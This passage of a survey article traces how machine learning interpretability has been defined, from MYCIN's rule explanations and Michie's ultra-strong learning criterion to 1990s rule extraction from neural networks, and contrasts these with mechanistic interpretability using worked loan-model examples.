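# Earlier definitions of interpretability in machine learning and how they differ from mechanistic interpretability

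## What a definition of interpretability has to settle

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand a model or its outputs. Some researchers treat "explainability" as a synonym. Others use that word only for explanations that a separate method produces for a model too complicated to understand directly. Computer scientists have wanted this kind of understanding since the 1970s but have not agreed on what it consists of. In *Interpretability and Explainability*, Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) reviewed techniques from the preceding thirty years and found no accepted definition. They suspected that a single definition for every purpose might not be possible or necessary, because interpretability depends so much on the field of use and on who receives the explanation.

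### Models, parameters and layers

A model, in this sense, is a mathematical function that takes facts about a case and returns a prediction. It contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer sets during training by using past cases with known outcomes. A lender, for example, might want to predict who will repay. For each past borrower, it knows yearly income in thousands of dollars, the share of that income that goes to debt payments, and the number of late payments in the last two years.

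A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, along with a constant. Training might produce this one:

score = 0.05 × income − 4 × debt share − 0.8 × late payments + 1

The lender gives a loan to anyone who scores above zero. An applicant with an income of 40, a debt share of 0.5 and two late payments scores −0.6, so the lender refuses her. With one fewer late payment, she would score 0.2 and get the loan. The whole model consists of four numbers, and each late payment lowers any applicant's score by 0.8 points.

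A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of questions. For example, it might check whether an applicant has more than one late payment and, if so, whether her debt share is above 0.3. If both are true, it refuses the application. Training selects the questions, their order and the thresholds. Some trees are short enough to memorise. *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bau, 2024) gives the example of START, which ambulance crews can apply in seconds to sort emergency patients.

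A neural network does its arithmetic in stages, or layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes a weighted sum much like the linear model's and then bends it, for instance by turning every negative result into zero. The number that a unit produces for a particular input is its activation. Parameters stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every applicant. A very small network for the lender could have two units between input and output:

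unit A = 5 × debt share + late payments − 3 (or zero, if that is negative)

unit B = 0.1 × income − 3 (or zero, if that is negative)

score = B − A

The same applicant has activations of 1.5 and 1, scores −0.5, and is again turned down. The arithmetic is no harder than before, but a late payment no longer changes the score by a fixed amount. Her second late payment decides the outcome, while for somebody with a debt share of 0.1, two late payments leave unit A at zero and don't affect the score. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) attribute much of the difficulty of non-linear models to the way the important inputs can differ from case to case, whereas in a linear model each input has the same importance for every case. Networks in practical use are also much larger, with thousands to many billions of parameters,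 and their units come without labels.

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of positions, roughly one per word or piece of a word. Their layers contain attention heads, which calculate how much each position should draw on the others and copy information between positions accordingly. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast attention heads with the blocks of ordinary units in the same layers, which work on each position separately and often supply stored facts.

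### What accuracy leaves out

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on test data, which they held back from training. But a model that relies on an accidental pattern in the training data can still score well, because the test data tend to come from the same source and contain the same pattern.

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs. An older type of classifier, which works from statistics of small image patches, recognised horses almost as well as a deep neural network, with average precision of 80.45 per cent against 81.60. The researchers computed how much each pixel contributed to each model's output. The network relied on the horse and rider, while the older model relied mostly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a photographer's source tag. When the researchers removed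 the tag, the older model no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse. These edits are stronger evidence than the pixel maps, which could themselves be wrong. The researchers later noticed that the network also used a shortcut, partly identifying aeroplanes by the plain blue padding at the edges of the image.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) creates such a fault on purpose by adding a small white square to the corner of every training picture of a car. One of its models learns to use the square as a sign of "car", and the book concludes that accuracy alone cannot distinguish a real signal from a shortcut that accompanies it in the training data.

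Text has the same problem. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection of true and fake news articles on which classifiers routinely score above 0.98 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed fakes and false alarms. A classifier given only each article's subject label scored a perfect 1.000, because the true and fake articles shared no labels. After Verma removed those labels, the name of the news agency behind the true articles, and thousands of duplicates, a linear model's score fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. But when Verma tested the trained models on a separately built collection of political claims, they ranked fake above true barely better than chance (0.54 to 0.57, where chance is 0.5).

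Verma's linear models had one weight per word or word pair. Anyone could inspect these weights, but they did not reveal the fault. Deleting the thousand single words with the largest weights left F1 at 0.926, because the signal was spread across the sources' whole editorial style. Testing on a second data set exposed the fault. So better testing can achieve some of what people want from interpretability, though a failed test does not by itself show what the model had been relying on.

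Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that people ask for interpretability when the formal objective, performance on test data, differs from what matters in use. A hiring model should serve productivity, ethics and the law, but only something like productivity is easy to express as a number to maximise. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this incompleteness and distinguish it from ordinary uncertainty. An engineer can quantify uncertainty about a missile's position, but a lender cannot list in advance every way a loan model might be unfair. By the same reasoning, they exempt some systems, such as machines that sort mail by postal code, because errors have minor consequences or because people trust the systems after long use.

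### Four questions

Anyone who defines interpretability takes a position, explicitly or implicitly, on what people should understand, who those people are, what counts as success, and how to check for it.

The thing to be understood may be as small as one decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish knowing the reasons for a particular output, such as the rejection of one loan application, from knowing general patterns, as a scientist studying galaxies would want to. Lipton distinguishes several kinds of transparency, one of which concerns the learning procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution, but he could point to no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Even in the two-unit network above, "You were refused because of your second late payment" is true of the first applicant but false as a general account of the network.

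A definition of interpretability has to settle who must understand the system. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) names six roles around any machine learning system. For a loan model, these are the people who built it, the staff who deal with customers, the senior staff who set the rules for decisions, the applicant, the earlier borrowers whose records were used in training, and the regulator. Their aims conflict. An applicant wants to know how to get a better score, but the lender may fear that she will use this knowledge to game the system. In Lipton's example from American credit scoring, a borrower can improve her debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits, without becoming more likely to repay. An explanation that serves the applicant well can therefore make the model worse for the lender. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition refers only to understanding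 by "a human", so it doesn't specify which of these people an explanation has to satisfy.

Success has at least two parts, which are easy to confuse. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, use "predictive accuracy" for how well the model fits the world and "descriptive accuracy" for how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. When an interpretation faithfully describes a bad model, descriptive accuracy is high but predictive accuracy is low. They also require an interpretation to be relevant to a particular audience. A patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may want different interpretations of the same genetic model, though these must be consistent with each other. Lipton allows for a looser standard, under which an interpretation can be informative without revealing how the model works. For example, a diagnostic system may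 help a doctor by bringing up similar past patients. Much of the later argument over explanations is about whether that kind of help is enough.

Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that most researchers tested interpretability by some version of "you'll know it when you see it". They set out three alternatives. Experts can try the explanation on their real task, as when doctors use it to make diagnoses. Lay people can try a simpler task, such as predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation. Or researchers can measure a stand-in, such as the number of non-zero weights, without involving people. This is easier, but it requires prior evidence that the stand-in tracks understanding. The test with the edited horse pictures instead checks whether an explanation is true of the model, which is separate from whether anyone understands it.

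### One loan model, several verdicts

Suppose the lender switches to a larger network, with thirty inputs, including postal code, and two layers of fifty units each. It has 4,151 parameters and predicts repayment correctly for 92 per cent of test cases. Every refused applicant receives a letter that correctly states the smallest change in her figures that would have got her the loan.

The model is interpretable to the applicant, who wanted to understand one decision well enough to act on it. The test is whether the change she makes works.

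A loan officer wants to predict the model's decisions. She studies two hundred letters and then guesses the outcomes of a hundred new applications, half of which succeed. She gets sixty right, and chance would give her about fifty, so judged by prediction she has learned only a little.

The regulator wants to know whether postal code serves as a proxy for ethnicity anywhere in the model. Every letter is true, but the regulator can't find this out even from all of them together, because the lender's software never proposes moving house as a change.

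A stricter critic holds that a person should be able to work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. The calculation takes 4,050 multiplications per applicant. Someone with a pocket calculator could finish it in a weekend and still have little sense of why the score came out as it did.

Then an engineer retrains the network from different random starting values. Accuracy stays at 92 per cent, but a third of the letters now recommend a different change. This is reason to doubt that the letters explain the learning procedure or describe lending risk in general.

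Finally, a researcher looks inside the model and finds five units in the first layer whose activations together track how fast an applicant's debts have grown. When she changes those activations, the scores change as she predicted. She understands one part of the computation and has evidence for her explanation, but she knows nothing yet about the other ninety-five units.

The network is the same throughout, except that the engineer retrains it. People may agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether it is interpretable, only because they answer the four questions differently. They could also disagree about the facts. If the letters were wrong, for example, the applicant's favourable verdict would no longer be justified.

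### Mechanistic interpretability and foundation models

The researcher in the last case was practising mechanistic interpretability, a field whose name dates from 2020. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), its practitioners commonly assume that activations encode meaningful quantities, called features; that successive layers combine these features in structured circuits; and that the circuits carry out algorithms which people can at least partly describe. Barez and colleagues also require causal evidence, which researchers get by changing something inside the network and observing the effect.

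Much of this newer work concerns foundation models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term for a model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. Its main example was GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3's developers trained it only to predict the next word of a text, but it could do simple arithmetic and write short programs when given a few examples in its prompt.

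Most older definitions were written with different kinds of models in mind. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that much early work used small or medium-sized models, such as decision trees and linear models, whose form made them easy to interpret. Lipton confined his analysis mainly to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. The loan network fits that setting because it performs one task and each of its inputs has a name. Bommasani and colleagues observe that with a foundation model it is hard to say even what the model can do, let alone why or how. When GPT-3 was asked to judge whether a film review was favourable, its success rate differed between two phrasings of the request, so an explanation of one answer may reveal little about the next.

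How much such an explanation covers depends on whether a foundation model uses the same internal mechanisms for many tasks or behaves like a large collection of separate specialized models, a question Bommasani and colleagues left open. If the mechanisms are shared, an explanation of how the model adds two numbers would also partly explain how it solves a word problem; otherwise, each task would need its own study.

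As Bau notes, practitioners still use decision trees and similar small, readable models where the inputs are few and have understandable meanings. The older definitions apply to these models much as intended.

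## Explanation in rule-based systems and Michie's criteria for learning, 1950 to 1988

The worry that people might not understand a machine that learns goes back at least to Turing (1950). *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* suggested writing a simple program and teaching it as one teaches a child, instead of programming an adult mind directly. Turing expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of the machine's inner workings, yet still able to predict some of what it would do. A programmer in ordinary computing, by contrast, wants a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing treated predicting a machine's behavior and knowing its inner workings as separate, and later definitions of interpretability differ in which of the two they require.

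For some decades few researchers had to face the problem. Bau relates that in the 1970s the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky steered research funding away from neural networks and towards symbolic programs, in which people write the knowledge and the logic themselves. The builders of medical programs found that such programs still needed explaining, even though people had written every line.

### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

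Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN during the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections and antibiotics. It was an expert system, a program that applies rules supplied by human specialists. One of its rules states that if an organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and spherical, there is strong evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it found the rules whose conclusions concerned identity and checked whether their conditions held, by applying other rules or asking the doctor.

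Its explanations began as a debugging tool. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, members of the project recall that Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule as Lisp code. The team realised that an English version would tell a doctor why the program was requesting a particular fact. Randall Davis later extended the idea into two commands, WHY and HOW.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce part of a consultation. The fifteenth question on the screen is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program prints Rule 37, with three of its conditions marked as already established: the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, meaning that it can live with or without oxygen. If the infection also came from outside the hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the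 organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. The doctor types WHY again. Now the program prints Rule 3, which uses the family to determine the organism's identity. The two answers form a chain:

hospital infection? → Rule 37 → family → Rule 3 → identity

HOW traces the reasoning in the other direction. When the doctor asks how the program established that the organism is facultative, the program prints that Rule 27 gave this conclusion a weight of 0.8 and gave 0.2 to the conclusion that the organism lives only without oxygen. When she asks how it established the Gram stain, it prints that she supplied that result in answer to question 11.

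To make this possible, the software kept a tree of its goals during each consultation. For each goal, it recorded which rules it had tried, whether they had succeeded and, if not, which condition had failed. It answered WHY questions by moving up the tree and HOW questions by moving down. It could also use this record to explain why MYCIN had not reached a particular conclusion, by looking up the rules that would have led there and reporting what had blocked them. The specialists' rules were all composed from about sixty building blocks, which had templates for generating the English, so a new rule needed no new explanatory text.

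These explanations were faithful, meaning they matched the process that produced the advice, because the software printed the rules it had executed. The project's members cite a survey in which 200 physicians rated good explanations as the most important requirement for such a system. But showing which rules the software used does not explain why anyone should believe them.

### Rules without reasons

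*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) describes this gap, which Clancey encountered when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach MYCIN's rules to medical students. He had expected to reuse MYCIN's existing explanations and was surprised by how little they helped students. Under one rule, a doctor should not prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight, because the drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, which people do not want. MYCIN contained none of this reasoning, so a student who typed WHY could learn only which rule needed the child's age and what that rule concluded. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls that in April 1975, three months after joining the project, he wrote an essay on why this rule was so hard to understand.

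The missing reasons matter outside the classroom too, because an expert has to know what a rule is for to judge when to break it. For example, a doctor needs to know that the rule against giving children tetracycline protects their teeth before she can weigh that risk against a life-threatening infection.

Clancey found that the rules also did not state the strategy behind them. A rule about patients on steroids checked whether the infection was meningitis before it checked whether the meningitis was bacterial. The rule's author chose that order for a reason, but the program did not record it. When several rules bore on the same goal, however, MYCIN tried them in numerical order. A doctor who wondered why one question came before another might therefore be looking for medical reasoning that had been left out, or for reasoning that had never existed. Other conditions rested on unstated assumptions.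 One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before it considered alcoholism, because its author assumed that children are not alcoholics. All of these conditions looked alike on the screen, as items in an if-then rule, so a person could read every rule in MYCIN and still misunderstand what some of them were doing.

Supplying the reasons for a rule is hard because a justification has no natural end. Clancey noted that a full account of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. Most people stop asking once they hear that the drug blackens teeth, since they already accept that black teeth are bad, so a satisfying explanation depends on what the listener knows. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they followed every day, many could not, or gave hesitant answers long afterwards. Clancey also observed that a false explanation can be useful. Medical students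 learned that "bacteria eat glucose" to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Biologists had discredited this explanation, but it still helped students apply the rule.

In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) tried to supply the justifications automatically. He compared existing expert systems to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing why the baking powder is there. The programmer knows the reasons while writing the program, but the program runs without them, so they get lost. Swartout therefore had a computer write the program and record how it did so.

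Swartout's test case was a program that gave advice on digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its poisonous one. An earlier version could explain itself only by translating its code into English. When a user asked why it needed the patient's calcium level, it printed that it was trying to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. For XPLAIN, Swartout wrote two separate bodies of knowledge. The "domain model" held facts about causes, such as that low potassium, high calcium and digitalis all make other parts of the heart more likely to take over its pacemaking, which can lead to a fatal rhythm. The "domain principles" held general methods, such as checking for a finding that contributes to the same dangerous change as a high level of the drug, and reducing the dose if that finding is present.

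The program writer searched the model for everything that matched this pattern, found low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a piece of code for each. It also recorded each match, so if a doctor typed "why?" when the adviser requested a potassium level, the adviser gave the causal argument for reducing the dose. If the doctor then asked about calcium, the adviser gave a shorter answer that pointed out the similarity to potassium.

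The method also exposed a medical error. The older adviser had treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as increasing patients' sensitivity to digitalis, but myxedema did not fit the pattern. Swartout went back to the medical literature and learned that the disease slows the removal of the drug through the kidneys, which calls for a different correction. A trace of the old program would have reported the mistaken step accurately but would not have shown that it was a mistake.

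XPLAIN's justifications went only as deep as the facts Swartout had typed in, and he used it to rebuild only parts of the adviser. He also considered the reverse procedure, in which software would start from a finished program and recover the principles behind it. This appealed to him because it might work on programs that nobody had designed to be explained. He thought it would be difficult, since the software would need just as much knowledge of the field and the same code could often be interpreted in several ways. Researchers who study a trained neural network must work in this reverse direction, because training produces no explanation of why the parameters have their values.

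### Weak, strong and ultra-strong learning

A learning program may also find a rule that no specialist has stated. In 1988 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, proposed judging such programs by whether people can understand and learn from their output, as well as by their accuracy. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) restates his three criteria. A weak learner predicts better as it receives more data. A strong learner also expresses its hypotheses in symbolic form. An ultra-strong learner must also teach its hypothesis to a person, who must then perform better than if she had studied the data alone.

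A neural network that assesses loan applicants satisfies the weak criterion if it becomes more accurate with data on more past borrowers. A program that learns a decision tree and prints it as rules satisfies the strong criterion. To test the ultra-strong criterion, the lender would need two similar groups of loan officers, one to study the records of past borrowers and the other to study the tree. Both groups would then judge new applicants without help, and the tree would satisfy the criterion only if the officers who studied it did better.

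This is demanding because the comparison is with people who saw only the data. Even a readable rule fails if any attentive person would have noticed it without help. The two versions also differ in whose performance they measure. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) states the last criterion in terms of "joint performance", which a lender might raise just by having its officers follow the machine's advice. Muggleton and colleagues instead test what people can do by themselves after the lesson.

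Michie's ultra-strong criterion had little effect for thirty years. According to Muggleton and colleagues, the definitions of machine learning that prevailed in the 1990s kept predictive accuracy but dropped comprehensibility, which was harder to measure. They could find no documented attempt to apply the ultra-strong criterion to any system.

### Making comprehension measurable

Muggleton and colleagues took their measure from the reading tests that schools give to children, in which a pupil reads a passage and answers questions about it. Their passages were logic programs, sets of rules such as "X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y". They define the comprehensibility of a program P for a population S, written C(S, P), as the mean accuracy with which a person from S, "after brief study and without further sight", can use P to classify new material sampled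 at random from the area that P covers. In symbols, let a(s, x) be 1 if person s classifies case x correctly and 0 if not. Then

C(S, P) = the average of a(s, x) over people s in S and random cases x.

The same measure works for people who have seen no program. If E is a set of training examples and M(E) is the program that a machine learns from them, then C(S, E) is people's accuracy after studying the examples and C(S, M(E)) is their accuracy after studying the program. Michie's ultra-strong criterion becomes

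C(S, M(E)) > C(S, E).

Under this definition comprehensibility belongs to a program and a population together. The same rules can score high with logicians and low with nurses.

Their first experiment tested what makes a program comprehensible. The participants were 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had taken a course in Prolog, a logic programming language. Each student saw a family tree and four short programs defining grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor, with "p" in place of each descriptive name. The programs used the words "father" and "mother" for some students and only codes such as "q1" for others. Two of each student's programs included an extra helper rule that defined "parent" under another meaningless name. Students answered seven questions about each program and suggested a meaningful name for "p", either before or after the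 questions.

Students who found the right name scored higher on all four programs. The table gives the mean number of correct answers out of seven, with the number of students in brackets.

| Program | Correct name | Wrong name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 (28) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) |
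| Ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) |

Students who were good at the questions may simply have been good at naming too, as Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge, so the results don't establish that people understand a program by recognising it as something they already know. Asking students to think of a name first did not improve their answers. Shorter programs were not always easier to understand either. The ancestor program was among the shorter ones, but it refers to itself (an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor), and students found it the hardest. The helper rule shortened the great-grandparent program from eight rules to three, but even then it helped only under the most difficult conditions, and the effect was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.09).

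Muggleton and colleagues tested ultra-strong learning in a second experiment, with 43 undergraduates who knew Prolog. They disguised the grandparent relation as a fictitious chemistry problem, in which students had to work out when a reaction was "exothermic". They gave the same examples to Metagol, an inductive logic programming system, which found the correct rules by searching for a logic program that fit every positive example and no negative one.

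Twenty-two students first studied the examples and answered seven questions, then saw Metagol's rules and answered seven similar questions. Before seeing the rules, 13 of them tried to state the rule themselves, and one got it right. Excluding that student, the group averaged 1.76 correct answers from the examples alone and 5.24 with the rules. A second group of 21 students did an unrelated task before seeing the rules and averaged 4.33. The difference between 4.33 and 5.24 could easily be chance. Expressed as accuracy, C(S, E) was about 0.25, and C(S, M(E)) was 0.75 for the first group and 0.62 for the second. Practice cannot account for the first group's whole gain, because the second group never tried the examples and also did far better than 1.76.

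This was the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning, though on a small scale. The rules described a simple relation, and the readers had training in the language Metagol used. The score of 1.76 is also suspiciously low, since five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers and guessing on those alone would earn 2.5 on average. Many students probably did not guess, and some of the improvement may reflect a greater willingness to answer.

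The experiment also shows how far Michie's criterion is from what Clancey wanted. The "exothermic" rule had no real chemistry behind it, so students could use it but could not have known why it held. It matters, too, that Metagol's rule was correct, because people who perfectly understand a false rule learned by a machine will repeat its mistakes and fail the test. Muggleton and colleagues accept that their result depends on effective learning. Later experiments on forward simulation avoid this problem by asking people to predict the model's output, whether or not it is right.

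### Explanations that made people worse

A correct, readable rule can also do harm. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of a machine's explanation as people's accuracy after studying examples with the explanation minus their accuracy after studying examples alone. A negative result means that people would have been better off without the explanation.

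The experiment used a disguised version of noughts and crosses, played on islands instead of a grid, in which people chose the better of two moves. A program called MIPlain learned a winning strategy for noughts and crosses, and the researchers turned this strategy into text and pictures. Under one of its rules, a player looks for a move that leaves her with two "pairs" and her opponent with none. A pair is two marks in a line whose third square is empty. By counting pairs, the player avoids having to imagine every possible reply. The rule for a win one move further off is longer and still requires her to look ahead.

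Some explanations led to significantly better play than unaided learning, and others to significantly worse. Ai and colleagues account for the difference with a "cognitive window", meaning that an explanation helps only if it is short enough to learn and people can apply it without holding too many intermediate steps in mind. A strong learner in Michie's sense is therefore not necessarily close to an ultra-strong one. People can read a hypothesis expressed in symbols, but reading and following it may take them more effort than solving the problem themselves.

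In a later study, people who received explanations in stages rediscovered merge sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists. Experts had to write the explanation templates for each of these experiments by hand. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to replace the experts with large language models. The task was to find a faulty component in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best strategy is to choose the test that splits the remaining suspect components most evenly. With eight suspect components, a test that splits them four and four yields one bit of information, while a test that singles out one yields about 0.54 bits.

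A logic-learning system learned this strategy, and language models translated its programs into plain English. Other language models rated these explanations above the handwritten templates that had worked in the earlier experiments. Human experts checked the highest-rated explanations for errors before using them. Participants then learned on their own, with the generated explanations, or with concise explanations written by an expert. Afterward, they worked on new problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list.

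The generated explanations gave no advantage over learning alone. The expert's concise version helped only participants who had done well at the start. Ai and colleagues describe these results as exploratory. Their language models date from early 2025 or before, so newer models might well write better lessons. The failure of the grading is more troubling for anyone who hopes to skip experiments with people. The models gave higher grades to depth and detail, which can make an explanation harder to use.

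*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes Michie's criterion of ultra-strong learning as a central objective for AI systems that carry out research. These systems should communicate discoveries in forms that improve scientists' own later work. Different scientists may need different explanations of the same discovery, so a system could meet the criterion for specialists in a field but not for everyone else.

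## Extracting rules from trained neural networks, 1986 to 1998

Training examples for a neural network specify only the inputs and the right answers. The training procedure determines what the hidden units, those between input and output, compute. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described a general procedure for doing this. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers to calculate how the output error would change with each weight, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The researchers also examined what their trained networks had learned, and in one small case they could explain the whole computation.

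### A network that detects symmetry

The network had a row of six input units, each either on (1) or off (0), two hidden units and one output unit. The output was supposed to come on when the row was symmetrical about its middle, as 101101 is and 101100 is not. No single input is evidence either way, so the task requires hidden units. The researchers started with small random weights and ran through all 64 possible rows 1,425 times. By then the total input to one hidden unit, A, was

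14.2x₁ − 3.6x₂ + 7.2x₃ − 7.2x₄ + 3.6x₅ − 14.2x₆

plus a bias, a constant that in this case was negative. The other hidden unit, B, had practically the same weights with the signs reversed.

Inputs in mirror positions have equal and opposite weights, so a symmetrical row sums to zero. For 101101 the sum is 14.2 + 7.2 − 7.2 − 14.2 = 0. The negative biases keep both hidden units off, and the output unit, which has a positive bias, turns on. For 101100 the sum is 14.2, which turns on hidden unit A, whose strong negative connection to the output unit switches it off. For 001101 the sum is −14.2, so A stays off, but hidden unit B receives 14.2 and switches off the output unit.

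Opposite signs alone would not be enough. If all the weights were the same size, positive on the left and negative on the right, the asymmetrical row 100010 would also add up to zero. In the trained network, the sizes are in the ratio 4:1:2 from the outside in, so each of the eight possible left halves produces a different sum, from −3.6 to 21.4, and only its mirror image on the right can cancel it.

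This explanation covers every possible input, and anyone can check it by hand. Bau treats it as an early case of interpreting a model after training and attributes it to the researchers' interest in the brain. They wanted to know whether a brain-like system could learn a reasonable algorithm from data alone, so they had to examine what it had learned.

Another of their networks, which was harder to interpret, learned two family trees of the same shape, one of twelve English people and one of twelve Italians. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", it had to activate the output units for the right relatives. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated nationality or generation. Yet of the six hidden units that took the person as input, one mainly distinguished English people from Italians, another encoded the generation, and another encoded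 the branch of the family. To make the weights easier to interpret, the researchers shrank each one by 0.2 per cent after every adjustment, so that only weights that helped to reduce the error stayed large. They identified what some units represented but did not trace how the later layers turned this information into an answer.

### Rules in place of weights

The symmetry network had 17 parameters, but typical networks of the following decade had hundreds or thousands. Researchers began to translate these networks into if-then rules like those that expert systems such as MYCIN already used. Zhou's *Rule Extraction* (2004) traces the idea to Gallant, who in 1988 built expert systems with a neural network as the knowledge base and wrote a routine that extracted rules from the network to explain the system's conclusions.

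Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, defined the task as producing a description that people can comprehend and that closely approximates the network's predictions. Under this definition, the description does not have to match the network's internal steps. As a standard for comprehensibility, Craven quoted Michalski's 1983 postulate that the results of machine learning should be symbolic descriptions similar to those a human expert might produce from the same observations, and that people should be able to take in each component as a single "chunk".

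A lender who wants rules could also learn them directly from past loans, without a network. Craven started with a network because, on some problems, networks predict better than programs that learn rules or trees. He hoped to keep most of that advantage in a form people could read.

By 1995 there were enough methods to need a taxonomy, and Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) provided what became the standard one in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. They warned that people might not realise the full potential of neural networks without some way of explaining them. The taxonomy's best-known dimension is "translucency", or how much a method uses the network's internal structure. A decompositional method extracts rules for each unit and then combines them. A pedagogical method treats the network as opaque and extracts rules that map inputs directly to outputs. Eclectic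 methods mix the two. Duch, in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, lists further dimensions, including the types of rule a method can express, how much computation it needs, and whether it requires a special form of training.

The taxonomy also has four criteria for the quality of the extracted rules, which Zhou restates:

- **Accuracy** is the share of test cases that the rules classify correctly.
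- **Fidelity** is the share of test cases on which the rules and the network give the same answer.
- **Consistency** means that rules extracted after different training sessions classify the test cases in the same way.
- **Comprehensibility** depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

In symbols, let f_N(x) be the network's answer for case x, f_R(x) the rules' answer, and h(x) the correct one. Then

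fidelity = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ h(x)]

Accuracy, fidelity and consistency all compare outputs. Two sets of rules could meet the consistency criterion perfectly and still cite different conditions, so an applicant could be given two different reasons for the same refusal. Comprehensibility concerns the rules themselves, but only their size.

Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998), in *The truth will come to light*, observed that most work still extracted rules from feedforward networks, in which signals pass only from input to output. According to Zhou, they added a "compositional" category for methods that extract a finite-state machine from a recurrent network. A finite-state machine is a set of states with rules for moving between them, and a recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself as it processes a sequence.

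### Rules from a single unit

Craven illustrates the decompositional approach with one unit that has five yes-or-no inputs. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, the bias is −9, and the unit comes on when the total is above zero. Suppose a lender uses this unit to approve loans:

total = 6 × job + 4 × home + 4 × savings + 0 × telephone − 4 × missed payment − 9

An applicant with a job, a home and savings scores 5, or 1 if she has also missed a payment. She gets the loan either way, so a rule for her case need not mention missed payments. An applicant with a job and a home but no savings scores 1 with a clean record and −3 without one, so her rule does need that condition. Nobody without a job can score more than −1. Three rules therefore describe the unit completely:

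- approve if job and home and savings
- approve if job and home and no missed payment
- approve if job and savings and no missed payment

The rules agree with the unit for all 32 possible applicants, and dropping any condition from any rule would make it wrong for somebody.

A computer can find such rules by testing combinations of conditions. Each input may appear in a rule as "yes", as "no" or not at all, which gives 3ⁿ candidates for n inputs. For a single unit, the signs of the weights reduce this to 2ⁿ. Having a job, for example, can only raise the total, so the search can skip rules that treat "no job" as a reason for approval. This leaves 32 candidates for this unit, which has five inputs, but more than a billion for a unit with thirty. Several methods limited the number of conditions in a rule to keep the search manageable, at the risk of missing longer rules.

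Craven describes another method, which Towell and Shavlik introduced in 1993. They grouped inputs with similar weights and treated the members of each group as interchangeable. In the lender's unit, a home, savings and a clean record each make a difference of four points, so the three rules reduce to one: approve if the applicant has a job and at least two of the other three. A condition of the form "at least m of these n" is called an m-of-n expression. It suits neural networks because a unit adds up evidence, and it often replaces a long list of rules that use only "and".

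For a network with a hidden layer, a decompositional method repeats the procedure for every hidden and output unit, then links the resulting rules. For example, a rule for an output unit might refer to hidden unit 2, whose own rules refer to the inputs.

### Why the unit-by-unit approach struggled

To write such rules, a method has to treat each hidden unit as either on or off. Craven objects that hidden units often take values in between. In the two-unit loan network, for example, the applicant's second late payment raises unit A from 0.5 to 1.5, which changes the decision from approval to refusal. Both units are on with or without that payment, so a rule based only on whether they are on cannot distinguish the two cases.

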